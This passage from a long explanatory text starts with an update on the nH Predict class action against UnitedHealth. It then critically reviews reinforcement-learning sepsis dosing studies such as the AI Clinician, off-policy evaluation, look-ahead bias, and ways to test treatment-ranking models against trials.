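*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that didn't provide the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed the company to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which again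 denied nearly all the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other members. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a separate class action on similar allegations.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and a date of around 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September, Elkins asked both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines, so both dates may change.

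## Recommending a series of doses: the sepsis studies

Many treatments require a series of decisions. In *sepsis*, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors* (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), and reconsider both doses many times a day. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm them.

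Each dose changes the patient's condition, which in turn affects the next dose. If fluids at 8:00 raise a patient's blood pressure by noon, the doctor will probably give less vasopressor in the afternoon. With a single decision, the analyst adjusts for the reasons behind a treatment but not for anything the treatment changes. The noon reading is both a result of the morning dose and a reason for the afternoon dose. Adjusting for it hides part of the morning fluids' effect, while ignoring it confounds the afternoon comparison. The analyst therefore has to take the decisions one at a time, adjusting only for what the doctor could have known before each dose.

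There are also far too many plans to compare directly. With 25 possible dose combinations every four hours, three days of treatment allow 25¹⁸ sequences, or more than 10²⁵.

### The AI Clinician

*Reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning in which software learns what to do in each situation to earn the largest total reward, even if the reward comes much later. Software can learn to play a game by trial and error, but medical researchers can't let it experiment on patients, so they train it on records of what doctors did.

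The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, split it into four-hour windows, and summarised each window with 48 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar windows into 750 *states*. The 25 possible *actions* combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. In the Boston data, the reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

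A rule that assigns an action to every state is a *policy*. To find the best one, the software calculates the value of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after getting dose a in state s, and R(s′) is any reward on arrival. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose doctors gave dose A 200 times in some state, after which 120 patients moved to a stable state with a value of 80 and 80 to a worse state with a value of 20. Dose A then has a value of 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55.4. If dose B sent half the patients to each state, its value would be 49.5, so the software would recommend A.

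But if doctors gave dose A to people who looked healthier in ways the 750 states don't distinguish, the software wrongly attributes their recovery to the dose. The error then spreads to every earlier state from which patients reach this one. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* gives the example that neither a clinician nor software can choose a vasopressor dose well without knowing about the patient's heart disease and what happened in the last 24 hours.

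As precautions, Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose doctors appeared to have stopped treatment as futile, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised that to 30%.

### Lower mortality where the doses matched

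In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to what the AI Clinician recommended, and it rose the further doses were above or below the recommendation. This pattern can appear even when the dose makes no difference, so it doesn't show that following the advice saves lives.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill. Their doctors give them no vasopressor, the software recommends none, and 5% die. The other 300 are severely ill, and 40% die whatever dose they get. Their doctors choose a wide range of doses, which match the software's recommendation in 100 cases.

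| Deaths | Doses matched | Doses differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 35 of 700 | no patients |
| Severely ill | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Everyone | 75 of 800 (9%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Mortality is more than four times as high when the doctor's dose differed from the software's, but only because doctors and software easily agree about patients who need nothing. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised this objection to the published curves and noted that a patient who got more fluid than the software advised may already have been sicker. They also noticed that the curves were inconsistent, since patients in Boston who got 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality, but a shortfall of that size made no apparent difference in the test hospitals.

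### Scoring a policy that no doctor followed

Komorowski and colleagues also estimated how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the AI Clinician throughout. Estimating the results of a treatment rule from old records in which nobody followed it is called *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method, *importance sampling*, extends propensity weighting to a series of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula for the value V of a new policy:

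V = (1/N) Σₙ wₙ × Rₙ, where wₙ = Πₜ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, and N is the number of patients. At each decision t, πₑ is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient got, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. The weight wₙ is the product of πₑ/π_b over all decisions in the patient's stay. If there is only one decision and the policy always picks the same dose for a given state, wₙ reduces to 1/eₐ(x) for patients who got the dose the policy picks and zero for everyone else.

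The problem is that each dosing decision multiplies a patient's weight. If doctors agree with such a policy half the time, each agreement doubles the weight and a single disagreement reduces it to zero.

| Decisions in a row | Share who follow the policy throughout | Patients left out of 79,073 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39,537 | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 2,471 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 77 | 1,024 |
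| 15 | 0.003% | 2 | 32,768 |

In this example, half the patients get the recommended dose at each decision, so overlap is excellent at any one decision. But only two patients get the recommended dose at all fifteen decisions, so the estimate depends on whether those two survived.

One way to avoid weights of zero is to soften the policy. For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician would choose its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but gives very little weight to those whose treatment departed from the policy. If the 1% is split equally among the other 24 actions, and doctors are as likely to choose the recommended action as the alternative, a patient whose treatment departs from the policy once counts for 1/2,376 as much as one whose treatment never does.

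Another remedy, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards but introduces some bias. Gottesman and colleagues found that the spread of the unweighted estimates was many orders of magnitude larger than the possible range of −100 to +100. They warned that this instability should also make people wary of the weighted estimate, which looks more stable but comes from the same few patients.

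A useful check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If one patient has a weight of 1,000 and 999 others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from four equally weighted patients.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used 18,377 intensive care stays to train and test policies, keeping 15% of them, about 2,750, for testing. The effective sample size was 162 for one policy that made decisions every four hours and 48 for another that made them every hour. The hourly policy had an estimated survival of 95.8%, but the 95% confidence interval, 93.5% to 97.9%, included the 94.1% survival under the doctors.

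Sun and Tang compared candidate policies and found that estimated survival was close to 100% for those with the smallest effective sample sizes and fell as the effective sample size rose. Chance would produce this pattern, because most patients in these records survived. When a handful of patients carry nearly all the weight in an estimate, they may easily all be survivors, and a search through many policies will turn up some policies for which this is true.

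The AI Clinician's score looks too good. In the test hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that the Boston stays lasted 14.4 windows on average. If the test stays were about as long, discounting makes each survivor count for about 100 × 0.99¹³, or 88. On that scale, the doctors' score implies that about 18% of patients died, close to the actual 16.4%, while the AI Clinician's score implies that about 2% would have died under its recommendations.

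This conversion is rough, but better dosing of fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths from sepsis. The 2018 paper said that all attempts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis mortality.

### When giving no drugs scores well

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy of giving nobody any fluid or vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models built during development. They asked how leaving sepsis untreated could be better on average, and explained that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy. Doctors nearly always treat the sickest patients, so if a policy withholds drugs from them, the deaths in that group lower the doctors' score but hardly affect the policy's.

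In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for giving no drugs comes only from the healthiest patients, and said it therefore can't be compared with the other scores. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. It recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it hasn't simply learned to do nothing.

That is a good answer to the criticism that the software avoids treatment, but it doesn't show that its score is right. Importance weights are meant to make the untreated patients in each state represent everyone in that state. They fail if those patients are healthier than treated patients in the same state, or if some states contain almost no untreated patients. Either fault could also inflate the score of a more active policy if the patients who happened to get its doses were healthier than the rest.

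The reply offered two further pieces of evidence. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the action the AI Clinician recommended more than 5% of the time, so most of its recommendations had some precedent. But at 5% agreement, only one patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended doses at three decisions in a row. The researchers also simulated 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This confirms that the model can predict the results of usual care, but it is little evidence about doses that doctors seldom chose.

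Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the system, using hourly windows and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one "cherry-picked" case proves nothing. They also pointed out that restricting the data to people who received both treatments leaves out the hard decision of whether to start them.

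They also observed that this patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in dose, and suspected that the reason was something outside the record. If so, the case illustrates another problem, because software trained on such records lacks that information too.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, reported a similar failure in their own work. They trained policies on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for those with the most severe organ failure. Such patients nearly always get aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. Because the records contained almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, they provided no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse, and the policies recommended a rarely tried option over one with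 known bad results.

When the same researchers let the software choose only when to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians used it. The tube was the only treatment it could recommend for patients it identified as needing more care. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort patients into 100 states, then repeated the process from different random starting points. On average, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, so a patient's recommended dose could depend on the random starting point. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%.

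Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They said it would need prospective testing before any clinical use.

### Doses paired with the wrong patient summary

Dividing a stay into windows also loses the order of events within each window. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 72 between 4:00 and 8:00, with no vasopressor, and then measures 70 at 8:30, 52 at 9:30, 74 at 10:30 and 80 at 11:30. A nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:40 in response to the reading of 52. The average for 8:00 to 12:00 is (70 + 52 + 74 + 80) / 4 = 69, above the usual target of 65.

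| How the software pairs them | Pressure "before" the drug | Pressure "after" the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and dose from the same window | 69 | next window's average |
| Summary from the previous window | 72 | 69 |
| Actual order of events | 52 | 74 |

In the top row, the software's data show a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues warned in 2019 that the AI Clinician could learn that such treatment is optimal. The summary of 69 is also partly a result of the drug, so the software treats an effect of the drug as a reason for giving it.

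The mistake can reverse a recommendation. Imagine 200 equally ill patients whose blood pressure has just dropped. Doctors give 100 of them a vasopressor. It restores blood pressure in 80, of whom 72 survive, and fails in the remaining 20, of whom 6 survive. The other 100 patients get no drug, their pressure stays low, and 60 survive. The drug therefore raises survival from 60% to 78%.

However, if the software uses summaries from the same window, it assigns the 80 patients who responded to a different state because their blood pressure is normal. The low-pressure state then contains only the 20 patients in whom the drug failed, 30% of whom survived, and the 100 untreated patients, 60% of whom survived. The software therefore learns to withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, and following that advice would cut their survival by 18 percentage points.

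An ordinary test would not catch the error, because researchers usually prepare the test records in the same way as the training records. In the low-pressure state, they would again find that about 60% of patients survived without the drug and 30% with it. At the bedside, though, the software has to recommend a dose before anyone knows how the patient will respond to it.

Researchers call this fault *look-ahead bias*. The remedy is to pair each patient state with the doses given in the next window. Sun and Tang, for example, use everything recorded up to noon to describe the patient's state at noon, then pair that state with the doses given between noon and 4:00. The software then learns from the same information it would have when making a recommendation.

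### What four-hour windows still hide

Shifting the pairing keeps information about the response out of the decision, but it doesn't recover the order of events inside a window. In the middle row of the table, the drop to 52 that prompted the treatment appears to come after it. In the record, the patient now appears to have been fine at 72, received a vasopressor, and got slightly worse.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often dividing records into time windows reverses the order of cause and effect. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they found more than 41,000 cases in which staff adjusted the dose because of a high or low glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Dividing the records into windows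 put the reading after the dose change it had caused in more than 70% of cases. The proportion was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings.

To test safely whether this matters for treatment, the researchers used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin-delivery systems. They split its 30 virtual patients into groups for training, tuning and testing. They first trained a fairly competent policy to act as the doctor, making decisions at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and recorded what it did. They then trained three kinds of software on these records, either with the original timings or divided into time windows, and had each one treat virtual patients it hadn't seen.

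With the original timings, the two methods designed to improve on past decisions did substantially better than the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the simulated doctor and scored up to 60% lower than with the original timings. These losses occurred even though the researchers had corrected for looking ahead by pairing each dose with the summary from the previous window.

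The researchers then applied a standard form of off-policy evaluation, *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model on old records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate. With windowed records, the method predicted that policies would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the baseline, when they actually matched it or did worse. A research team relying on those predictions could have tested a harmful policy in a trial.

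The simulation probably exaggerates the damage somewhat. Its decision times were random, whereas a real doctor acts sooner when a patient deteriorates, and it tracked far fewer measurements than an intensive care unit does. In real sepsis records, Sun and Tang found only modest differences between policies trained on windows of one, two, four and eight hours. The one-hour and two-hour windows gave slightly better and more stable results. But they had to judge the policies by off-policy evaluation on windowed records, the kind of test that failed in the simulation.

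Few researchers have checked such policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained reinforcement learning on past data. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. The review also found that 43 of the 50 studies had converted the timings to regular intervals.

### When to start vasopressin

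A more recent study avoids some of these difficulties by addressing a narrower question. Septic shock is sepsis with persistently low blood pressure. Doctors usually treat it with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add another, vasopressin, but no trial has established when to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained software to decide each hour whether to start it.

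They developed the rule using 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The reward combined survival in hospital with shorter-term measures such as blood pressure, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. The shorter-term measures give the software feedback during the stay instead of only at the end, but somebody has to decide how much each measure should count.

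| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In hours when doctors acted as the rule recommended, the odds of death in hospital were lower, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis weighted patients to adjust for their recorded condition over time, which a simple comparison of matched and unmatched doses does not do. Weighted importance sampling also gave the rule a higher estimated score, by 31 points on the combined reward scale (15 to 52). The comparison for this score was a policy trained to copy the doctors, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study. In the 628 California test patients alone, the interval for this difference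 was −48 to 129.

The rule still differs greatly from what doctors did. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 14% started in the recommended hour. Hourly decisions also make complete agreement rare. If each hour's decision independently had a 95% chance of matching a rule, treatment would match it for a full day in 29% of patients and for the five days that the study covered in 0.2%.

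Hidden differences in severity could make the rule look either worse or better than it is. Doctors tended to give vasopressin to sicker patients, so if the adjustment missed some of that severity, treatment that matched a rule recommending the drug for nearly everyone would look more dangerous than it is. But doctors may also withhold vasopressin from patients they expect to die regardless of treatment, which would make the rule look better. The records also lacked the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control, either of which could affect treatment and survival.

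Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, so a fairly weak missing factor could explain the whole result. Taking the square root of the odds ratio, a common approximation when deaths are frequent, gives a risk ratio of 0.90 and reproduces their figure. The same calculation for the upper end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

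The finding also depended on how the data were analyzed. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour windows or weighted every part of the reward equally. Reducing the discount γ from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). A clinician has no obvious reason to prefer the settings that produced the stronger result.

One of the checks for hidden bias is hard to interpret. The researchers tested a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began, expecting to find no effect, and the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). But their rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, typically at four hours. If early vasopressin helps most people, we might expect giving it to everyone at two hours to help too. The benefit may depend on choosing the right moment for each patient, or the rule's apparent benefit may not be real.

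Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule to treat patients. A trial could compare the rule with usual care and with starting vasopressin early in every patient. The second comparison would show whether the hourly recommendations add any benefit beyond using the drug more often.

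## Checking the estimates before use

Before a hospital uses a treatment ranking engine, someone should test its estimates on patients whose records were not used to build it. It is fairly easy to test how accurately the engine predicts outcomes, but much harder to test whether it ranks treatments in the right order.

### Accurate predictions, wrong order

The usual tests measure discrimination and calibration using the treatments patients actually received. In this invented example, an engine estimates the chance of success on drugs A and B from the records of 1,000 patients in each row. Doctors give A mostly to mild cases, so 80% of A's patients have mild disease, compared with 20% of B's. The records don't include severity. Among patients of the same age and severity, B's success rate is always five points higher.

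| | Engine predicts | Success among those who got it | Success if all such patients got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, drug A | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Younger, drug B | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| Older, drug A | 44% | 44% | 35% |
| Older, drug B | 31% | 31% | 40% |

The engine is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.74, but it ranks A above B at both ages, although B is better at both. As with the pneumonia model, testing it on next year's patients wouldn't reveal the mistake. In *From algorithms to action*, Van Amsterdam and colleagues made this point about prospective validation, the most respected test of a prediction model's accuracy.

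Choosing the model with the highest AUC would also select the wrong one. A model that used only age would have an AUC of 0.70. One that predicted the correct figures in the last column would have an AUC of 0.67 and would look badly calibrated. The backwards engine has a higher AUC than both because, in these records, the choice of drug is a clue to how ill the patient was.

These tests are still worth running because they can expose an engine that has learned the quirks of its training data or that suits a different kind of hospital. But "calibrated" can mean several things, and Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*. *Mean calibration* requires only that the average prediction equal the average result. *Moderate calibration*, the usual meaning, requires predictions to match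 average results at each level of predicted chance. *Strong calibration* requires them to match for every combination of patient characteristics, which real models can't achieve. If an engine gives equal numbers of women and men a 70% chance of success, and treatment succeeds for 80% of the women and 60% of the men, its 70% predictions are moderately but not strongly calibrated.

The estimated difference between two drugs needs its own test, because errors in the predictions for each drug may cancel out or add up. An engine that overstates success by ten points on both drugs still gets the difference right. If it is three points too low on one drug and three points too high on the other, it will estimate a true advantage of four points as either an advantage of ten or a disadvantage of two.

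### Checking a difference that no patient shows

An analyst can check a predicted 70% chance of success against the actual success rate among patients who received that prediction. A predicted ten-point advantage of drug B over drug A is harder to check, because each patient takes only one of the drugs. The usual solution is to take a randomised trial of A against B, group its patients by predicted advantage, and compare the success rates of the two drugs within each group.

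Suppose a trial compares treatments A and B in 2,000 patients. Among the 500 with the largest predicted advantage from B, the success rate is predicted to be 12 percentage points higher on B than on A. In that group, treatment succeeds in 150 of the 250 patients given B and 125 of the 250 given A, a difference of 10 points. This is close to the prediction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the true advantage could easily be much smaller than predicted.

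*Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* describes fitting a line through such groups, with predicted benefit on one axis and observed benefit on the other. A perfect model gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope of 0.5 would mean that patients differ in benefit only half as much as the model predicts.

The *c-for-benefit* measures how well a model ranks patients by benefit. The analyst pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient with the same predicted benefit. A pair scores +1 if only the treated patient has a good outcome, −1 if only the untreated patient does, and 0 if both or neither do. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different scores, the pair with the higher score also had the higher predicted benefit. Random predictions give a c-for-benefit of 0.5.

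Even an excellent model can't score close to 1, because luck affects the outcomes in every pair. Suppose treatment raises success from 50% to 70% in half of patients and does nothing for the rest. A model that perfectly identified the two halves would score only 0.56. A related measure starts with the patients who have the highest predicted benefit and tracks how the average treatment effect changes as the analyst includes more patients. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* applied this measure to a kidney disease.

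Groups and smoothed curves require the analyst to choose how many groups or how much smoothing, and the choice can change the verdict. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid this with a running total. They sort the trial's patients from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest, and after each patient k they calculate

Cₖ = (1/n) × [k × (r₀ − r₁) − Σδᵢ]

where n is the number of patients in the trial, r₀ and r₁ are the death rates among the first k patients on the control and the treatment, and Σδᵢ is the sum of their predicted benefits. Suppose the model predicts that treatment would prevent 10 deaths among the first 1,000 patients, but 8% of the controls and 5% of the treated patients die. The observed benefit is then 30 deaths per 1,000, and the running error is 20 deaths, divided by n.

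A calibrated model's running error drifts only by chance. If the model exaggerates the differences between patients, the error rises across patients with small predicted benefits and then falls across those with large ones. After rescaling, a calibrated model's running error behaves approximately like Brownian motion, a well-understood random walk. This makes it possible to test formally whether the error strays further than chance would explain. No earlier method provided such a test for treatment effects.

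Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried the method on GUSTO-I, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. They built one model from 13,342 patients outside the United States and another from a random tenth of them, then tested both on 17,168 American patients. The test strongly rejected the smaller-sample model (p < 0.0001), which had exaggerated the differences between patients. It narrowly failed to reject the larger-sample model at the usual 5% level, with p-values of 0.063 and 0.055 in two versions of the test. That result isn't much reassurance, because the larger-sample model still underestimated the average benefit by more than a third. The better drug reduced deaths among the American patients by 1.2 percentage points, and the model's average prediction was 0.45 points too low.

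In simulations, the test was reliable with 10,000 patients, detected only large errors with 2,500, and had little power to detect errors with 500. It also needs a yes-or-no outcome and a randomised trial, which most questions people ask an engine lack.

Where a trial exists, it can test the engine's advice as well as its estimates. Suppose a trial randomly assigns half of its 2,000 patients to each drug, and the engine would recommend A to 1,200 of them and B to 800. About 1,000 patients will have received the drug the engine recommends for them, and their success rate estimates the success rate if every patient received the recommended drug. This comparison is fair because the drugs were assigned at random, unlike in the sepsis records, where comparing patients whose treatment matched the advice was misleading because doctors chose the doses.

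### Individual effects in new trial data

Recent tests on trial data have been discouraging. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, which enrolled 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They built each model on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. They also tested models built on one trial on patients from the other. These are some of the c-for-benefit scores for death or dependency at six months.

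| Method | Patients used to build the model | New patients from the same trial |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| DR-learner with random forests | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 |

All 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in new patients. Chen and colleagues also checked 16 of the methods by comparing predicted and observed benefits within groups. For 14 of them, the individual predictions were less accurate than assuming that every patient gets the average benefit. The models were no better at predicting benefit when tested on the other trial, even though many of them predicted outcomes well.

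The effect of aspirin may hardly vary between patients, in which case no method could have ranked them by benefit. But the methods produced a wide range of estimated effects and labelled some patients as harmed by aspirin. A doctor who relied on those labels would have withheld a drug that helps on average. In simulations where the effect did vary, simple regression recovered the variation when the analysts specified the right formula, while the causal forest did poorly.

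Ranking patients correctly may not be enough either. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Schefft, Stuke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from 923 participants in two trials and tested on 666 in three others. The outcome was improvement on a 27-point depression scale. In all three test trials, the quarter of participants with the highest predicted benefit gained more than the quarter with the lowest, by 1.2, 2.3 and 4.4 points. Only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 8.6.

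Even so, the quarter of participants with the lowest predicted benefit did better with the therapy than without it, by 1.2 to 8.5 points across the samples. Withholding therapy from them would have reduced the whole group's average improvement by 0.25 to 2 points. The model didn't identify anyone who should be denied therapy, but it might help a clinic decide whom to treat first when places are short.

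### How often records agree with trials

The models in those tests were trained on data from randomised patients. A ranking engine is trained on ordinary records, so confounding adds to its errors. Researchers can measure this added error by using records to answer questions that trials have also answered, then comparing the results.

The best-known attempt is RCT-DUPLICATE (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*), which used three American insurance claims databases to emulate 32 drug trials. The team chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, registered each protocol before comparing outcomes, and used propensity scores to match patients on more than 100 characteristics.

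| | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Database estimate within the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

The team decided what counted as a close emulation after the fact, so the contrast between the last two columns may be somewhat exaggerated. One reason for disagreement is that claims data don't show drugs given in hospital, so an emulation misses any benefit in the first few days. In *Design differences explain variation in results*, Heyard and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to treatment that began in hospital, trials that made patients stop their existing drugs, and effects that took time to appear.

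Individual trials show how much adjustment can achieve. The figures here are hazard ratios, where a value below 1 favours the first treatment in each comparison.

| Trial | Trial result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure drugs) | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
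| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the distortion in the two diabetes comparisons. In IMPACT, the database and the trial gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. The ONTARGET result is the most worrying for an engine that ranks blood pressure drugs. The trial found almost no difference, but the database showed a 17% lower event rate on one drug, with a confidence interval of 10% to 23%. This was one of the close emulations, and it even counted as partial agreement on significance because the trial had set out to show only that one drug was no worse than the other.

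The hazard ratios from the databases and the trials differed widely within individual pairs, though the database ratios weren't consistently higher or lower across all the pairs. If a trial showed a 15% reduction in events, the usual spread of differences would put the database result anywhere from a 42% reduction to a 24% increase. Part of that spread is due to chance in both the trials and the databases, but it is still far too wide for ranking drugs that differ by a few per cent.

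A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. Across 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, the correlation between estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close emulations. The emulation came within 20% of the trial's estimate in 59% of pairs. Agreement was better for registries and linked databases than for claims or electronic health records alone, the data that recommendation engines usually have.

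Most of these analysts could look up the trial's result before they started, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. RCT-DUPLICATE registered two emulations before the trials reported, and both agreed with the trials. But Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 questions where studies of routine records came out before the trials. Those studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment. When no trial exists, an engine must also estimate benefits without a trial result to compare them with.

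### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatments shouldn't affect. In the earlier example of 80-year-olds, doctors gave drug B more often to frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty. Suppose neither drug affects pneumonia, which 5% of robust patients and 15% of frail patients get within a year. Pneumonia will then appear in the records of 7% of patients on A and 11% of those on B. The drugs can't have caused that gap, so the two groups must differ in some way that the analysis missed.

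This check can detect unmeasured confounding when there is no trial, using outside knowledge about what the drugs don't affect. It doesn't measure how much the main result is distorted. In the example, a four-point gap in pneumonia accompanies a 12-point distortion in the success rates. The check also misses any hidden factor that affects success but not pneumonia.

RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 control outcomes, including *positive controls*, for which the drugs have a known effect. The databases gave the expected result for 83% of the 35, but the controls were a poor guide to which emulations agreed with their trials. In the emulation of TRITON-TIMI 38, which compared two drugs that prevent clots, patients on one drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia, which neither drug should affect, yet the main result agreed with the trial. In the IMPACT emulation, pneumonia rates were about equal,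 as expected, but the main result was in the opposite direction from the trial's.

A failed control is a good reason to investigate. An engine's developers could run dozens of controls automatically and withhold any ranking whose controls fail, although some wrong rankings would still pass.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

Predictions are harder to test once doctors act on them, as in the earlier lung cancer example, where doctors withhold radiotherapy from the patients it would help most. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients, and a model correctly predicts that 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours will survive six months. The hospital then stops offering radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, and only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive.

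| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| All patients | 1,000 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model causes 200 extra deaths, but its AUC rises because withholding radiotherapy widens the survival gap between the two groups and so makes outcomes easier to predict. A committee that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

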